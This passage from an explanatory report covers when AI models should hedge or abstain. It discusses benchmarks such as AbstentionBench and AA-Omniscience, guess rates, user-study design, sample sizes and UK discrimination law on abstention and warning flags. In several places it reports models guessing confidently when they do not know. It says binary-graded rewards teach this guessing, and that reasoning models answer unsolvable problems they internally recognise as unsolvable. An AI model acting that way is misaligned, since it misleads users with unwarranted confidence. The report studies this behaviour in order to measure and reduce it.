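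This ranking leads to two thresholds, one for hedging and one for answering plainly, but their positions depend on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, abstaining 0, a hedged wrong answer −4 and a plain wrong answer −20, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The model should hedge rather than abstain when 8p − 4(1 − p) is positive, which means p is above 33%. It should answer plainly rather than hedge when 2p is greater than 16(1 − p), which means p is above 89%. If a hedged wrong answer were worth −16 instead, because users tend to ignore the hedge, both thresholds would be 67% and the model would have no reason to hedge.

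The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when it doesn't know something and avoiding conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also treats needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as faults, so hedging every answer would not meet its standard.

Neither company's document gives a confidence level at which the model should start to hedge or abstain. Benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading also undermine the guidance in both documents, since a model that admits it doesn't know an answer scores no better on that question than one that invents an answer.

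## Testing which policy serves the people who use it

A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" can't help a builder decide when a system should say it. Some newer tests score abstention. They need only a model and a set of cases with known answers, so they are easy to run, and they can show that a confidence score is too weak to base any policy on. Finding out what people do with the outputs requires an experiment with users.

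### How well a model ranks its own mistakes

The area under the risk–coverage curve is the error rate averaged over every level of coverage (the most confident 1% of cases, the most confident 2% and so on up to 100%). In the 100-case example that introduced Chow's rule, where the model makes 15 errors, the average is about 4.6%. It would be 15% if the scores were unrelated to the errors, and about 1.3% in the ideal case, where the 15 errors have the 15 lowest scores. Rabanser calls the distance between a model's curve and the ideal curve the selective classification gap and identifies five sources of it, including inherently unpredictable cases.

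The average can hide a difference that matters to a particular product. These two invented systems have the same average error rate over five levels of coverage:

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| System B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 15% | 6% |

A is the better choice for a builder who plans to release only the most certain fifth of outputs, and B is better for releasing four-fifths. Once a builder knows roughly what share the system will release, the error rate at that coverage is more useful than the area.

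### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions have no answer as asked. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog, the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. They cover six situations, including missing details, false premises and facts that may have changed since the model's training. Some of the maths questions are word problems with the facts deleted and only the last sentence kept.

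The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the researchers also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, and found it generally high. A small language model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. If it misjudges abstentions and answers at the same rate, a real 10-point gap in recall between two models would appear as about 7.6 points.

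Larger models did hardly any better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same recall. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. The models often expressed uncertainty in their working but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

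These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current products. They still fit the evidence that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, so part of the problem was easy to fix.

### AA-Omniscience: guessing when the model does not know

Many questions have a good answer that the model lacks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle these, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Each model is prompted to answer only if it is confident, and it answers from memory, without web access. A second model then grades the replies.

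| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Right | 1 |
| Accurate but not precise enough | 0 |
| Withheld | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 |

The total per 100 questions runs from −100 to 100. As in training, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, so the score suits users for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A model that withheld every answer would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

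Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + withheld).

This is how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, measured as the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it does not get fully right.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. On the new set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard lists a guess rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

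A low guess rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model with a high guess rate can also score well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its guess rate is about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Its score is still high because it answers most questions correctly and has few left to guess on.

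Guess rates are easiest to interpret when two models are equally accurate. In the original test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right. The table shows what a user would get from each of them, and from two hypothetical models with recent guess rates, after asking 1,000 such questions.

| Model | Right | Guess rate | Wrong | Partly right or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 390 | 64% | about 390 | about 220 |
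| GPT-5 (high effort) | 390 | 81% | about 494 | about 116 |
| Invented, with Gemini 4 Argon's rate | 600 | 4% | 16 | 384 |
| Invented, with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate | 600 | 59% | 236 | 164 |

A GPT-5 user gets about 100 more wrong answers than a Grok 4 user and no more right ones. The difference in wrong answers between the two invented models is 220.

A developer can lower the guess rate without losing right answers. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured guess rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

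The two benchmarks treat hedges differently. AbstentionBench counts expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, so "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1894" would probably qualify. AA-Omniscience records an abstention only when a reply gives no answer, so the same sentence would be graded right or wrong. A builder therefore can't use either benchmark to decide whether a model should hedge or abstain.

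None of these tests measures what users decide. How much harm the 236 wrong answers do depends on how many of them users check, and the 384 blanks or partial answers may do harm too, depending on what users do without a full answer. Some researchers assume that people who receive no prediction decide as they would without AI, but the hospital experiment cast doubt on that assumption.

### Which groups to compare

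An experiment on users needs at least five groups, because each comparison between groups tests something different. One group has no AI, one sees every output, one sees every output with its confidence score, one is told when the system withholds an uncertain output, and one has uncertain outputs withheld without being told.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Every output shown, against no AI | Whether the AI helps at all |
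| Outputs with scores, against outputs without | Whether scores help people weigh the outputs |
| Announced abstention, against silent withholding | The effect of the notice |
| Announced abstention, against outputs with scores | The effect of removing the doubtful outputs |

The researchers should assign each participant to one group at random and use the same cases in every group. Separate groups avoid the contrast between marked and unmarked cases that may have inflated the notice's effect in the camera-trap study. Participants in the group without AI should work without it for the whole session, so that tiredness isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI, as it may have been in the hospital experiment.

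### Realistic cases and a real filter

People's trust in a system depends on how often they see it fail, so the mix of cases in the test has to resemble real use, and so does the mix in the practice examples. In the camera-trap study, the practice examples made the model look far more reliable than it was in the main task.

A realistic mix requires many judgments, though. If one case in ten is doubtful, a participant who judges 40 cases sees only four doubtful ones. Researchers can include more doubtful cases and then reweight the results, but participants who keep seeing wrong outputs may trust the AI less than real users would. As a compromise, researchers can run most of the experiment with extra doubtful cases and give a smaller group of participants the real mix as a check. With either mix, the AI's accuracy on the doubtful cases should match its accuracy on such cases in use, because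 showing an output helps more as that accuracy rises.

Withholding also needs testing with two filters: the confidence threshold the product would use, and a perfect filter that uses the known answers to withhold only errors. If people do no better with the perfect filter than with every output shown, improving the confidence scores won't make withholding worthwhile. If the perfect filter helps but the product's threshold doesn't, the builder should work on the scores before changing the wording of the notice. The hospital experiment tested only a nearly perfect filter, so it couldn't distinguish between these cases.

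### What to record

Two policies can be equally accurate but lead to different kinds of errors. Suppose that, in 100 cases, one policy leads to 10 missed diseases and 10 needless treatments, and another leads to 18 and 2. Both are 80% accurate. If a missed disease is five times as bad as a needless treatment, the first policy does 60 units of harm and the second does 92. Researchers should therefore report false negatives and false positives separately, so that each hospital or bank can apply its own weights.

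Testers should also record how long people spend on each case. A notice may improve accuracy by making people look longer, which is worthwhile only if they have the time. These records would also show whether people then spend less time on other cases.

Withholding doubtful outputs can change how people use the outputs still shown. When the AI is confident, people in both groups see the same prediction. If their accuracy on these cases differs between the groups, the policy must have changed how people treat the AI in general, as happened with the self-rated experts in the personal-finance experiment.

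To separate good reliance from bad, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. They can ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's output, which gives a baseline for every decision but changes the task, because people may defend their first answer. They can instead average the answers for each case from the group without AI, which is less precise but avoids this side effect.

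One short session, like the one in the hospital experiment, can't show what happens after people get used to a policy. They may pay less attention to a warning by the hundredth time they see it, or they may learn that a blank does not mean "no". Researchers can check for such changes by comparing early decisions with late ones, ideally over several sessions. They should tell participants whether they were right only as often as real users find out, because constant feedback would speed up learning.

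### How many people such an experiment needs

Suppose people are right 60% of the time under one policy and 55% under another. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 60% and 55%, this gives

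7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530 decisions per group.

Because the difference is squared, detecting half of it takes about four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same person are correlated, since some people are better at the task or more willing to trust the AI. If each person makes m decisions, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

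| Decisions per person | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 10 | about 2,220 | 222 |
| 40 | about 4,510 | 113 |
| 100 | about 9,100 | 91 |

Longer sessions save fewer and fewer participants. With this correlation, no session length would bring the requirement below 77 people per group.

If the question is how to handle doubtful outputs, only doubtful cases count towards these totals. If each person sees four such cases, each group needs about 440 people, and five groups need 2,200. If each person sees 20 doubtful cases out of 40, each group needs about 150 people, and five groups need 750. The chest X-ray study had 227 radiologists and the hospital experiment had 259 clinicians, so even the smaller total would be hard to reach with specialists. Studies of specialists may have to test two or three policies and leave the others to studies with the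 general public. The fact-checking researchers' method of predicting the results of several policies from one experiment would also reduce the number of participants needed, where its assumptions hold.

Measuring each type of error separately can require more cases than the calculated sample size suggests, because only some cases can produce a given error. Detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 41% takes about 360 independent decisions per group on patients who need the treatment. If 40% of the doubtful cases involve such patients, each group needs about 900 decisions on doubtful cases.

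A result from a few dozen cases may not carry over to others, however many people take part, so it is better to draw many cases and have each participant judge a random selection of them.

### Unequal effects on groups of people

A policy can improve average accuracy and still make a system worse for some of the people it affects. Sargeant and colleagues cite a finding by Jones and colleagues (2021) that selective classification, which withholds a model's least confident outputs, can widen accuracy gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst. This happens when the model's confidence is misleading for one group, so the outputs that remain for that group aren't reliably the better ones. This invented example has 900 people in group A and 100 in group B.

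| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident outputs | 700, 98% right | 40, 60% right | 740, 96% right |
| Doubtful outputs | 200, 70% right | 60, 75% right | 260, 71% right |
| Accuracy if the system shows everything | 92% | 69% | 90% |
| Accuracy of outputs left after withholding | 98% | 60% | 96% |
| Coverage after withholding | 78% | 40% | 74% |

For group B, the filter withholds more than half the outputs and shows the worse ones, even though its results in the last column look excellent. A test should therefore report coverage and selective risk for each group, as well as the errors in people's final decisions.

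Detecting unequal effects takes large samples. If two groups each make up half the cases, finding a 5-point difference in how much a policy helps them takes roughly 6,100 decisions per arm of the experiment, about four times as many as finding a 5-point effect overall. If one group makes up only a tenth of the cases, it takes about 17,000 per arm. Researchers can reduce the required sample by including more cases from the smaller group.

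### Abstention or a warning flag

Sargeant and colleagues ask which policy carries less risk of unlawful discrimination in the UK. They compare selective abstention with selective friction, which keeps the uncertain prediction on screen and adds a yellow flag to make the decision-maker pause. In their model, the system intervenes when the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is too high:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

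where p is the probability of "yes". H is 1 at 50% and 0 at complete certainty. A cutoff of about 0.72 corresponds to intervening between 20% and 80%, the same range as Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2.

They apply legal analysis to two hypothetical uses, one in consumer credit and one in predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An organisation can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

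Under-represented groups tend to receive more uncertain predictions, so abstention would send more of their loan applications to an officer working without the AI. Those applicants may wait longer and get less consistent decisions. The lender would also have to explain why it did not use a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds for each group, or adding a flag. Friction gives every applicant the same AI-assisted process and lets the officer use the information in the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally preferable to abstention, though not automatically lawful.

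They did not test whether it leads to better decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A lender might ignore the flag and accept an uncertain prediction that someone will default, or treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model predicted would repay. Suppose the system flags 10% of favourable predictions in group A and 30% in group B, and lenders reject a fifth of the flagged applicants in each group. They would turn away 2% of the favourably rated applicants in group A and 6% in group B, even though they treat every flag alike. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

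The camera-trap study is the closest experimental comparison. In it, people were about three points less accurate when the deferral notice included the model's prediction. This result can't settle the question for lending, because the pictures had no groups of people to treat unequally and the model was right only half the time. But it shows that the legally safer design may not be the more accurate one.

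Sargeant and colleagues call for studies of whether flags lead to different override rates across groups. Researchers could give loan officers pairs of applications that have the same prediction and flag and differ only in details that suggest the applicant's group. A difference in overrides within the pairs would then come from the officers. A separate count of how often the system flags each group would measure the model's contribution.

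After launch, an organisation could continue the test with the records that Sargeant and colleagues recommend keeping: the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the person disagreed. UK public bodies also have a legal duty to investigate unequal effects. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was.
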